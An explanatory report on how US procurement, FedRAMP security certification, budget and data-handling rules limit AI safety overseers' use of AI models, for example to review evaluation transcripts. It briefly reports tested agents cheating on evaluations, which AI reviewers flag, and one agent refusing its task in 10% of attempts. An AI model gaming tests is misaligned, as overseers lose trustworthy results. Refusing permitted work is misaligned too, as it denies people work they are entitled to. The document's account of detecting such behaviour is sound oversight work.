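# Procurement, security authorization and budget rules that limit government use of frontier AI

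## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and what must happen before they can use AI at work?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their overseers are the public bodies that test, monitor or regulate them. Much of an overseer's work is writing code and reading long records, and current AI models can do a good deal of both. Before government staff can use a developer's models, someone must find the money, put a contract in place, clear the service for security, allow the necessary information to be entered into it and approve the use inside the agency. Most of these requirements are older than the technology. Together they affect how much AI labor (analytic, coding or research work that models do under staff direction) overseers can use.

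### The overseers and their work

The main US overseer is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a research unit of the Commerce Department that reports to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers cooperate with it voluntarily. It was called the US AI Safety Institute when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind. The Commerce Department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as the innovation-policy group SSTI reported, made it industry's main point of contact in the government. It got its present name in 2026, when an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

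Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its more than 100 technical staff test leading models before and after release and advise policymakers. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so the safety documents that companies must keep and hand over matter more to its staff than to officials in Washington.

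The daily work of these staff is clearest for CAISSI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams. The Cyber team measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and the Chem/Bio team does similar work for chemistry and biology. The Agent Security team attacks AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) to see whether an outsider could hijack them. Frontier Assessment builds the infrastructure for large, quick evaluations and writes reports and memos for officials. Partnerships drafts guidelines and manages the agreements with developers. Applied Systems studies models in real workplaces, including how far they raise productivity. At the end of September 2026 none of the six teams was hiring, so any extra output has to come from existing staff.

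Coding models are an obvious help in building tests, which is largely programming, but the best-documented use of AI models is reading test transcripts. Each time a model attempts a task, the evaluation software saves a transcript of its messages, the tools it used and what those tools returned. AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from agents based on nine models working on 71 hacking exercises, an average of ten attempts per model per exercise. Transcripts can show why an agent scored poorly. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which would have looked like inability from its low pass rate alone.

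CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes manual review of every transcript as infeasible and reports using three AI models to do it. Each model received the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that test and information about the intended solution. It returned a score, a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the messages a person should look at. CAISI then averaged the models' confidence ratings and reported the cases that reached 5 or more. Throughout the process, people checked detections and rewrote the criteria. Overseers therefore already use AI for some of their work. Models can also draft memos or compare a company's safety report with its earlier commitments, but an omission in a memo is harder to catch than a false alarm that points to a specific message.

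Developers usually charge for inference, which means running a trained model, by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A token is a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. If each of the 6,390 British transcripts were as long as a 90,000-word novel, which overstates their length, each would have about 120,000 tokens, and reading them all once would take about 770 million. At $0.75 per million tokens, the input price that CAISI (2026) recorded for the small model GPT-5.4 mini, that would cost about $575, or $1,700 for three reviewers, plus a little for their answers. Stronger models cost more. Agents also use far more tokens than a single reading does, because they reread their material at each step. In the same evaluation, CAISI allowed up to a million tokens, on a weighted count, for each of 285 hacking challenges.

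### Testing a model and putting it to work

CAISSI staff handle models that the public has never seen. By May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. It would be easy to conclude that these staff already have the best AI available for their own work. They may not. In a test, the model is the thing under examination: evaluators set it tasks in a controlled environment and record what it does. A model that serves as labor reads the office's own files, writes code that the office will run, and can put its mistakes into the office's findings. The risks differ, and so do the permissions. (The reviewer models that read transcripts count as labor, even though they work inside an evaluation.)

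The Commerce Department has both restricted its staff's use of DeepSeek, a Chinese model family, and tested one of its models. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on govt devices* (2025) quoted an email telling staff that access to DeepSeek was "broadly prohibited" on government equipment. They were not to download it or even view its website. Thirteen months later CAISI, a unit of the same department, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks on cloud-based processors. It found the model about eight months behind the frontier, and cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. If the 2025 instruction was still in force, it would have barred the CAISI staff who tested the model from viewing DeepSeek's website on their work laptops.

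This is consistent because the website sends whatever a user types to a company in China, while a downloaded copy on hardware the tester controls need not send anything. Congress made a similar distinction for the Defense Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the law bars the department from using or acquiring DeepSeek's systems but lets the secretary waive the ban, case by case, for purposes that include research and evaluation.

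### Five permissions, one analyst

An analyst on CAISSI's Cyber team might have several thousand logs from a recent evaluation and want to use a coding agent, a model that writes programs, runs them and corrects them based on the results. The agent would convert the logs to a common format, sort the failed attempts by cause and flag those where the tested model seems to have cheated.

She first needs money for inference, which is a running cost. An agency can pay for it only from an appropriation, a law that lets the agency spend a set sum for a set purpose and period. CAISSI's whole allocation is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A bill of a few thousand dollars is small by comparison, but someone still has to have budgeted for it.

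A contract must then cover the service. She may be able to use an existing one, because the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, keeps long-term government-wide contracts and runs USAi.gov, a platform through which agencies reach AI models. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *DOC AI Strategy Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), USAi.gov is the platform for the whole department. If it offers a suitable coding agent, a contract is already in place. GSA can also remove a provider. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) recounts that GSA took Anthropic off both USAi.gov and its contract schedule after President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. GSA restored the company after a judge blocked that directive on March 26.

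The service must also meet security requirements. Part of this work may already be done, because FedRAMP assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. An agency official must still sign an authorization to operate, which accepts the risk of running that particular system. This is harder for the coding agent the analyst wants, because it runs programs on a machine that holds government files, whereas a chat window returns text.

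Even a cleared service may not be allowed to receive her logs. Developers often give the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so a transcript from the Cyber team may contain a working attack on real software. It may also expose how a company's unreleased model behaves, and the coding agent may well belong to that company's competitor. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* names commercial secrecy as one reason evaluators sometimes cannot share transcripts. That passage is about publication, but the concern applies at least as much to sending transcripts to a competitor's servers. Logs from classified testing need even stricter protection.

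Her own department, Commerce, comes last. *U.S. Department of Commerce Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* (Epley, 2024) set out a policy of centralizing the approval and monitoring of AI under the chief AI officer and supporting units. Brian Epley was both chief information officer and chief AI officer at the time, and he held both posts when he prepared the department's next compliance plan in September 2025. An analyst in a small research unit may therefore depend on an office two levels above her, whose staff are responsible for AI use in every bureau of the department.

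She doesn't have to get the five permissions in this order, and she can seek some of them at the same time. But they come from different people with different concerns, and any one of them can stop the work by refusing.

### The 30-day window

The time this takes has mattered more since June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer that takes part can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The order's section on the framework cannot be read as creating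 a licensing requirement. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, while the Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role.

News coverage often described the period as 30 days before public release. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) did so, and also reported that an early draft had allowed 90 days and that companies had pushed for a shorter period. The order's wording is narrower, because if a developer shares a model with selected companies first, the period ends when they get it, which may be well before public release.

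The 30-day review window is short. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model. An evaluation at that pace would leave eight days of the window for writing advice and for the developer to act on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the framework's weaknesses that the review may be too short to identify risks and that major developers may decline to take part.

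With a deadline like that, even an ordinary administrative delay matters. Waiting ten days for permission to put logs into a tool would use up a ninth of a 90-day window and a third of a 30-day one. Permission that arrives after the window closes comes too late for that model, but it may help with the next, since a contract or security authorization usually outlasts a single evaluation. The worst delays are therefore likely to come from issues that staff must settle again for each evaluation. Data handling is the obvious candidate, because the order makes early access subject to confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements that could differ between developers.

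Early access also does not supply the labor. The order tells officials to help agencies obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but the purpose is to defend systems. Three days later Trump signed a separate memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security professionals. It is unclear whether that includes analysts in a civilian department.

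### Binding constraints

The binding constraint among the five permissions is the one whose removal alone would change how much AI the overseers use, and it may not be the most irritating one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the analyst has 10,000 logs to process in a month and each permission allows a different number.

| Limit | Logs allowed now | With double the budget | With the data limit lifted |
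|---|---|---|---|
| Money for tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Ceiling in the contract | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Usage quota on the cleared service | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Size of the locally approved pilot | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Logs that may enter the tool | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Logs actually processed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The number of logs processed equals the smallest number in the column. Doubling the budget or agreeing to a more generous contract would not raise it, because neither the budget nor the contract sets the tightest limit. Lifting the data limit would add 2,000 logs rather than 9,000, because the size of the pilot would then be the tightest limit.

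If the pilot also stopped at 1,000 logs, lifting only one of the two limits would achieve nothing, so neither would count as binding on its own. Someone who tried the reforms one at a time would wrongly conclude that the rules were harmless.

Staff time can limit the use of an AI tool more tightly than any permission does. Suppose a tool flags one log in ten and an analyst has time to check 200 flagged logs a month. She can properly use the tool on at most 2,000 logs a month. If a data limit holds her to 1,000, lifting it would let her reach 2,000, but further rule changes would not help until the tool produced fewer false alarms or she had more time.

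## How is a cloud AI service cleared to run on US federal systems?

Clearing a cloud AI service on security grounds takes two decisions, one by FedRAMP, a program inside GSA, and one by the analyst's department. Both were called "authorization" until May 2026, but FedRAMP now calls its decision a "certification". A certification gives the department evidence to rely on, but the department still has to sign its own authorization.

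### From the security law to the agency's signature

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which Congress first passed in 2002 and rewrote in 2014, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach could do. This duty still applies when a contractor holds the information. NIST writes the technical standards.

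The agency first rates its own information. Under a NIST standard called FIPS 199, officials ask how much harm would follow if an outsider read the information (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity) or if staff could not reach it (availability). Limited harm is rated low, serious harm moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm high. The whole system takes the highest of these ratings. A leak of the attack code in the analyst's logs could do serious harm, so confidentiality rates at least moderate. An altered copy or a day's outage would matter less, because her team keeps the originals, but the system is still rated moderate overall.

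The rating determines which security controls the system needs. FedRAMP's older path, known as Rev5, checks services against the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls. The controls range from encryption and sign-in rules to plans for handling a break-in, and FedRAMP's list for moderate systems has more than 300. The provider and the agency split responsibility for the controls. For example, the provider secures the data centers and encrypts stored files, while the agency decides who gets an account, which features to switch on and what staff may upload.

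An outside assessor then tests the provider's share. The provider hires and pays this firm, an arrangement that Dudley (2026) describes as a conflict of interest in the ProPublica article *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*. An assessor that often fails its clients may lose business. Company auditors work on the same terms, and regulators address the problem by inspecting them. For cloud services, the main protection is that FedRAMP and then the agency read the assessor's report, so much depends on how closely they read it. In January 2026 FedRAMP (2026) proposed that providers disclose what their assessments cost, but it shelved the plan in February after public comment.

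If FedRAMP accepts the evidence, it certifies the service and lists it in a public catalogue, the FedRAMP Marketplace. FedRAMP's *Timeline* traces the program's basis in law to an act of December 2022, which covers only unclassified information. (The Defense Department has impact levels of its own, and classified networks need separate approval.)

The agency's authorization to operate (ATO) comes last. Under the draft rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in May, agencies must complete their own authorization before using a cloud service inside a federal information system. The agency must start from the existing certification package, review the provider's guide to secure settings, plan how it will monitor the service and send FedRAMP a copy of the signed letter. It may not add security requirements unless its head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need. This should stop agencies from repeating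 work that FedRAMP has already done. The draft set no deadline for the agency's decision, so a certified service can wait indefinitely.

FedRAMP covers only cloud services. If CAISI downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, it would not need FedRAMP authorization, but the system would still need an authorization to operate (ATO).

### The old path

FedRAMP was slow for most of its history. By mid-2024, according to FedRAMP (2025), it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, averaging under 50 a year over the previous five. More than 75 services that agencies had already authorized were waiting for its review, and a few months later the queue was close to 90. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that the final review alone took more than a year and sometimes nearly two.

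A new provider also had to find a sponsor, an agency willing to authorize the service first and take it through the process. Sponsorship took a lot of work, and according to one trade group, several agencies never sponsored anything. Even with a sponsor, a provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years. A small oversight body would have been a poor sponsor. It might want an unusual tool that no large department had asked for, and it would have had to supply the security staff to review it.

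Delays continued after approval because a provider had to ask permission before making a significant change to an authorized service. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, put the wait at 4 to 12 months. Many companies responded by building a separate version for government and changing it less often. FedRAMP described these versions as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial originals. AI developers now release new models every few weeks, so a wait that long would have left government staff several models behind.

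### FedRAMP 20x

GSA announced a new path, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It does not require an agency sponsor. Providers report on Key Security Indicators, which are measurable security outcomes, and automate as much of the measurement as possible, whereas under Rev5 they describe in writing how they meet each control.

For example, a Rev5 document might state that all administrators sign in with a second factor, and an assessor might check a sample of accounts. Under 20x, a script could query the live system, report how many administrator accounts comply, and run again the next day. The assessor's job shifts towards checking that the script measures what it should. This partly answers Dudley's objection, because FedRAMP and the agencies can see measurements as well as the opinion of a firm that the provider pays. But the conflict of interest remains, since the provider still hires the assessor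 who examines the scripts.

FedRAMP tested the approach in public. In the first phase, FedRAMP (2025) asked providers to automate a first check of every indicator, have an assessor validate the method and show how they had done it. Twenty-six providers took part, and by the end of September 2025 FedRAMP had granted 13 pilot authorizations at the Low level.

A government shutdown delayed the start of the second phase, at the Moderate level, which ran from November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP opened it only to companies that had passed the first phase, AI services on a priority list and a few kinds of security tool, and received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) concluded that the indicators adapted easily to the higher level. Reviews went faster when providers clearly defined what would count as a failure and when assessors had reviewed the validation code. However, assessors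 were unsure how deeply to test, which is a weakness because the system's users rely on them to notice what a script leaves out.

Phase three opened the path to all providers. FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24, and they remain in effect until the end of 2028. Applications for the entry-level class opened on August 3 and those for the two middle classes on August 31, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set out. The rules become mandatory for all providers, including those with older certifications, on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027.

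### Faster reviews with fewer staff

FedRAMP cleared its backlog while losing most of its staff. It completed 144 authorizations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about three times its earlier annual average, and cut the final review to under 30 days. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from a peak of 80 in January 2025 to 20 in July, then recovered to 28 by September. MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026* gives a target of about 43 for the following year. The budget also fell, from about $24 million in fiscal 2024 to about $10 million for fiscal 2026, partly because supplementary pandemic-era funding ended.

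Dudley's article warns about the staff losses, among other things, and notes that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, targeted the office early. FedRAMP's account of the same year reads partly as a response. FedRAMP said that the program was already in crisis, that its staff put nearly everything else aside to work through the queue, and that automation would let a small team cover thousands of services. It also called hiring and keeping qualified people its biggest risk, and it entered fiscal 2026 with nearly ten full-time posts unfilled. FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) shows that it was recruiting cloud security engineers in spring 2026.

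The approval figures do not settle the argument, because FedRAMP's governing board had changed the purpose of the final review. Reviewers now checked whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, and no longer tried to eliminate all risk themselves. Such reviews are quicker even if staff are no more efficient. They also leave more of the judgment to the official who signs the ATO, and FedRAMP had blamed a few overburdened agency security teams for holding up change requests under the old system. The number of later breaches in services that passed the shorter review would be better evidence than the number of approvals.

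### Certification classes

In May 2026 FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High labels with classes. A class describes how much evidence a provider has promised to supply and how often, not how secure the service is. FedRAMP notes that some companies with excellent security choose the cheaper classes to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

| Class | Nearest old label | Uses for which FedRAMP presumes the evidence adequate | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
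|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, testing and very low-risk work such as processing public information | 7 |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems; some moderate or high ones with extra safeguards | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems; some high ones with extra safeguards | 1 full, about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level | None |

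If the analyst's system rates moderate (the middle column), a Class C service is the straightforward choice, but her department could also accept a Class B service and add its own safeguards. For instance, it could have her strip the attack code out of each log before uploading it. That takes time and may remove the part of the log she wants the model to read.

Class A lets an agency try a service based on security assessments the provider already has from elsewhere. FedRAMP intends Class A to be temporary, and a provider that wants an agency to use its service long term must move to another class.

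A company seeking Class D, the highest class, for the first time might have no open route for a while if FedRAMP's Class D pilot runs late. For now, new services that want this class must use Rev5, which closes to new applicants in June. FedScoop reported that FedRAMP planned the pilot for the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027). FedRAMP published proposed requirements for the pilot on October 15 and announced changes to it a month later.

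### Priority for AI services

In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers (the CIO Council) asked FedRAMP to move AI services to the front of the queue. FedRAMP agreed, for cloud services that give federal workers a conversational AI for "routine and repeated use". The criteria of FedRAMP (2025) require that a service:

- has enterprise features, namely single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of user accounts, access controls based on a person's role, and real-time analytics;
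- guarantees the separation and protection of data, so that no model information from training on a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without authorization;
- shows demand from at least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or has a specific recommendation from the CIO Council;
- is available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing set of government-wide contracts;
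- can meet the requirements for 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

These criteria fit a general office assistant but exclude coding agents, services that only let programs send text to a model, and specialist tools for reading evaluation transcripts, because none of these is a conversational service for ordinary staff. The demand test also puts offices that oversee AI at a disadvantage. A tool that suits CAISSI and perhaps two other testing offices would need demand from four large agencies besides Commerce, or the backing of the CIO Council. Small companies that are not on the GSA schedule are also excluded. FedRAMP's staff were already stretched, and GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects, so the excluded products may have waited longer than they would have without the policy.

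ChatGPT Enterprise joined the list on September 2, 2025, and was still the only entry in June 2026. OpenAI planned to finish 20x Low by early November, but the Marketplace lists its certification date as January 9, 2026. The six-week government shutdown that fall probably accounts for part of the delay. Services could also be certified without being on the list. According to FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government*, the Google service of that name received its 20x certification on January 21, 12 days after ChatGPT.

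The list helped overseers indirectly. OpenAI's package covers both its chat product and its API (the interface through which programs call a model), and the API is the part overseers could use to run a transcript reviewer over thousands of logs.

### What agencies could use in late 2026

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, received the first full Class C certification after meeting all the final rules, Will (2026) reported on November 3 in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. It previously held a pilot certification. The final rules require more assurance than the pilot did, as MeriTalk noted, so ChatGPT's pilot Class C certification rests on lighter requirements than Perplexity's full one. The Marketplace has labeled pilot certifications as such since October 21.

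| Service | Position under 20x | Agency authorizations on record |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full Class C | GSA and the Department of Agriculture |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Pilot Class C | 1 |
| Gemini for Government | Pilot Class B | 2 |
| Anthropic product | In the pipeline | None yet |

Nearly 100 products, including Anthropic's, had entered the 20x pipeline by then. The last column looks very low for products that millions of people use elsewhere. The count for ChatGPT comes from FedRAMP, whose Marketplace page still showed one authorization letter in late November. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot products widely but that it lacks the data to show this. The figures are therefore a minimum, and they do not show how many agencies have stopped at the second signature. If agencies do use the service widely, many either have not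 sent FedRAMP the required letters or use it under another agency's authorization.

Agencies do have AI for high-impact systems, although 20x has no Class D service. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists Gemini for Government at FedRAMP High under Rev5 and at Class B under 20x. Google Cloud says the Class B version covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity, which rules out the analyst's logs, but the High version could in principle take them. Both versions have the same name, so she would need to know which one her department had deployed.

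Agencies can also use a developer's models through another company's clearance. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists Anthropic's Claude models, up to Opus 4.8, among those that customers can call through Google's authorized services. Google maintains the authorization for the infrastructure but does not validate the compliance of other companies' models. An agency using Claude this way must therefore judge the model's compliance itself, which makes its decision harder than it would be with Anthropic's certification.

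Most recently, on November 16, FedRAMP announced a pilot, called Class G, for services that the government runs for itself. In August, FedRAMP proposed exempting these services from most of its rules if the responsible agency's authorizing official asked. USAi.gov, through which Commerce staff use AI models, appears to be one of these services, so the pilot could matter more to the analyst than another commercial certification would.

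### How a new model reaches a certified service

Certification covers a service, but the models inside it change. Since early 2026, providers have been able to notify agencies of significant changes without first asking permission, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping a government version that is updated more slowly, as FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explained. The final rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) make this the standard procedure from January 2027, with a grace period for services already certified.

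Under FedRAMP, a new model usually counts as an "adaptive" change if it is added to an AI service the agency has already approved and does not expose federal data to any new service. The provider must notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing the change, so FedRAMP's rules would allow agencies to get a new model on the day of its commercial release.

Stricter rules apply to a "transformative" change, such as a new AI capability that handles federal data differently by sending it to another company's service or training on it. The provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 business days before, then report once it has finished and once it has verified the result. It should also bring in an outside assessor where the security questions need human judgment. The provider does not need advance approval unless FedRAMP has required it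 as part of a corrective plan. An agency that objects to the change can stop using the service.

OpenAI's releases give some idea of how long agencies wait for new models. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its service had reached FedRAMP's Moderate level and that agencies could use its most powerful models there, including GPT-5.5. On August 4, 99 days later, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models had become available through the FedRAMP-authorized ChatGPT Enterprise. If GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's best model in April, government users waited less than 99 days for GPT-5.6, and possibly far less. The wait for GPT-5.5 may have been days or months, but the April announcement does not include the commercial release date needed to calculate it.

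Certifying the product itself took much longer. ChatGPT Enterprise received its certification 28 months after OpenAI launched it in August 2023. Most of that wait came before FedRAMP 20x was open to it, and some of it may reflect OpenAI's priorities more than FedRAMP's pace. Still, the comparison suggests that overseers now get new models quickly through a certified service but may wait a long time for a product that isn't certified.

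Government versions lag behind commercial ones more in features than in models. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* described the latest model family as generally available through the government API. But the government version of ChatGPT supported only chat, and it searched a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. The mode for longer pieces of work was still to come. The desktop app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was in limited rollout after the April announcement had promised it "soon". Government customers could run Codex from a command line, but only in one specific version and with a configuration file they had to request from OpenAI. They also could not convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace to the government service and had to move their users to a new one. FedRAMP's reforms have removed an incentive for separate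 government versions, but OpenAI was still running one.

The analyst wants an agent that can sort logs, and the command-line version can do that if her department authorizes it. But if she needs the agent to send her files to another company's tool that OpenAI has not yet included in the certified service, adding that tool would probably count as a transformative change. The thirty business days that apply to such a change are six weeks, longer than the entire early-access period the June executive order allows for a new model.

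## Which information may an overseer put into an AI tool?

A signed authorization lets the analyst log in to a service, but whether she may paste information into it depends on the information itself. Federal rules sort information by the harm its release could do, and separate rules protect companies' secrets. Her evaluation logs can fall under both.

### Public, controlled and classified information

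Anyone may read information that the government or a company has published. Agencies also hold much unpublished material that no law or policy specifically protects, such as a team's meeting schedule. They must still secure it under FISMA, but it needs no special handling.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect (32 CFR part 2002, reproduced in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, 2016). It includes information that the government creates or possesses and information that others hold on its behalf, but not a company's own records on its own servers. So if a developer sends a confidential log to Commerce's testing center, the government's copy can be CUI even though the developer's original is not.

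Most controlled unclassified information (CUI) is "CUI Basic". The underlying law gives no handling instructions for it, so agencies apply one uniform set of controls. "CUI Specified" is information whose underlying law sets specific controls. Agencies must rate the confidentiality impact of CUI Basic as at least moderate. A commercial service that processes CUI for an agency counts as a federal information system, even if it also has private customers, and must meet the same requirements as the agency's own computers.

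CUI status does not ban the use of information in AI tools. The government created the CUI program because agencies had invented their own markings, which obstructed sharing. Agencies may now restrict unclassified information only in ways the program allows, and they should share it when doing so serves a lawful government purpose.

The *Trade Secrets Act* (18 U.S.C. 1905) bars federal employees from disclosing, without legal authority, company secrets they learn on the job. These include a firm's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" and its financial details. An employee who violates the Act faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must be dismissed. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, part of a collection of federal enforcement records, showed two in fiscal 2026 as of August. Dismissal is probably the greater worry for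 an analyst. The Act also applies to a few other groups, but not to the staff of an ordinary AI vendor. If a log leaked from the vendor's servers, the vendor would be liable for it under its contract or other trade-secret law.

Executive Order 13526 defines three levels of classified information by the damage that disclosure could do to national security. Confidential is for damage, Secret is for serious damage and Top Secret is for exceptionally grave damage. The Atomic Energy Act separately protects information about nuclear weapons.

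The Defense Department turns these categories into "impact levels" for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, defines four of them in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

| Information | Impact level | FedRAMP baseline, in the older labels |
|---|---|---|
| Not controlled, including public | IL2 | Moderate |
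| CUI | IL4 | Moderate |
| CUI needing more protection; unclassified national security systems | IL5 | High for national security systems |
| Classified, up to Secret | IL6 | High |
| Above Secret | None in the guide | None in the guide |

The last row is also called "IL7", but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) describes that term as "semi-official".

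From IL4 upward, the service's administrators must be US citizens, US nationals or "US persons", a term that includes permanent residents, and the data must stay under US jurisdiction. The department is also supposed to hold the encryption keys, so that the cloud company's staff cannot easily read stored files. These levels do not bind Commerce, although DISA lets other agencies use its guidance. But vendors advertise them, and they give a civilian office a rough idea of what information a service can hold.

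### Four documents

Suppose the analyst has four documents on her desk and would like a model to read each of them.

The easiest case is a safety report that a developer has published with a new model. Its contents are public, so even a service with a low security rating, such as FedRAMP Class A or B, could process it. An overseer at the Commerce Department still cannot paste it into a personal chatbot account, because the department's AI policy allows staff to use only AI products that its chief information officer has evaluated and approved (Epley, 2025, *AI Strategy Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*). Her question may also be more sensitive than the report. If she asks whether it mentions a flaw that her team found last month, the prompt contains an unpublished finding.

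The developer's confidential pre-release test logs almost certainly count as CUI, because they concern a company's processes, the overseer has them because of her job, and the Trade Secrets Act forbids her to reveal them. She needs an approved service suitable for moderate-impact information, which in FedRAMP's terms usually means Class C or the older Moderate label. Logs from the classified test that the NSA uses to decide which models are "covered" would probably need a classified system.

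Whether uploading the logs counts as disclosure depends on the Act's phrase "not authorized by law". Pasting them into a consumer chatbot would plainly make them known to an outside company. A service that processes information for the agency, under a contract that forbids other uses, is more like an outsourced filing system, and agencies are expected to use such services under the CUI rule. The argument that using one is not disclosure is strong but not conclusive, because the logs' owner never agreed to this recipient. Written consent from the developer would largely remove the doubt.

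Whether an internal draft finding is CUI depends on what it contains. The rule treats "re-use", which includes paraphrasing controlled information in a new document, as handling that information, so a draft that summarizes the confidential logs needs the same protection as the logs. A draft about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in a downloadable version, might contain no company's secrets, in which case the overseer could put it into a lower-rated approved tool. In either case, she has a practical reason not to use a tool made by the company whose model the draft criticizes.

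The last document is a threat assessment classified Secret. Only a model running on a system approved for Secret information may process it. No FedRAMP class is sufficient, because FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. A Top Secret assessment would need a more restricted system. Classified documents normally carry a marking on each paragraph, so she may be able to copy the unclassified paragraphs into an ordinary approved tool, subject to any CUI controls. If she uploads the whole document to that tool by mistake, security staff must trace and erase the "spill".

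### When one company's model reads another's secrets

Unlike the weather service, which is also part of Commerce, the department's center for testing AI models must consider whether a chatbot's maker competes with the companies the center writes about. By May 2026 the center had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which sell most of the models that would do its work best. If the center put one company's confidential log into another's chatbot, it could reveal a competitor's secret to the chatbot's maker.

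A model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed while it runs, so OpenAI's model would not retain anything from reading Anthropic's logs. The risk is that the service around the model may save the text and the answers. Employees who look for misuse may read what it saved, and a misuse filter would pick out logs full of attack code. The company could also use saved text to train its next model.

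How much a rival could learn from a transcript depends on which model produced it. A transcript from a public model contains little that the rival could not get by buying access and running the same test. Transcripts from an unreleased model, or from a version without safeguards, could show how capable the company's next product will be and where it is weak. CAISI's method of having three models review each transcript therefore raises few difficulties when the tested model is public. If the tested model is unreleased and the three reviewing models come from three different companies, a competitor's secrets would be put into at least two of them.

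Contract terms deal with some of this. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, covered the main terms in its 2025 memo M-25-22. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, agencies must bar vendors from training "publicly or commercially available" AI on nonpublic inputs and outputs without the agency's express consent. This should stop OpenAI from training the next ChatGPT on Anthropic's logs. But the wording might not cover a research model that OpenAI never sold, and the agency, not Anthropic, decides whether to consent. Anthropic also would not be a party to the contract, so it might have no direct way to enforce the terms.

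The same memo lets vendors collect and retain agency data only when they need it to perform the contract. Vendors may therefore still keep some data, and the agency usually cannot check how they have interpreted "need." DISA's guidance describes a stronger protection for stored files. If the agency alone holds the encryption keys, it can destroy them and make the vendor's copies unreadable, with no need for the vendor's cooperation. This does not protect text while the model is processing it, because an ordinary service must decrypt the text first.

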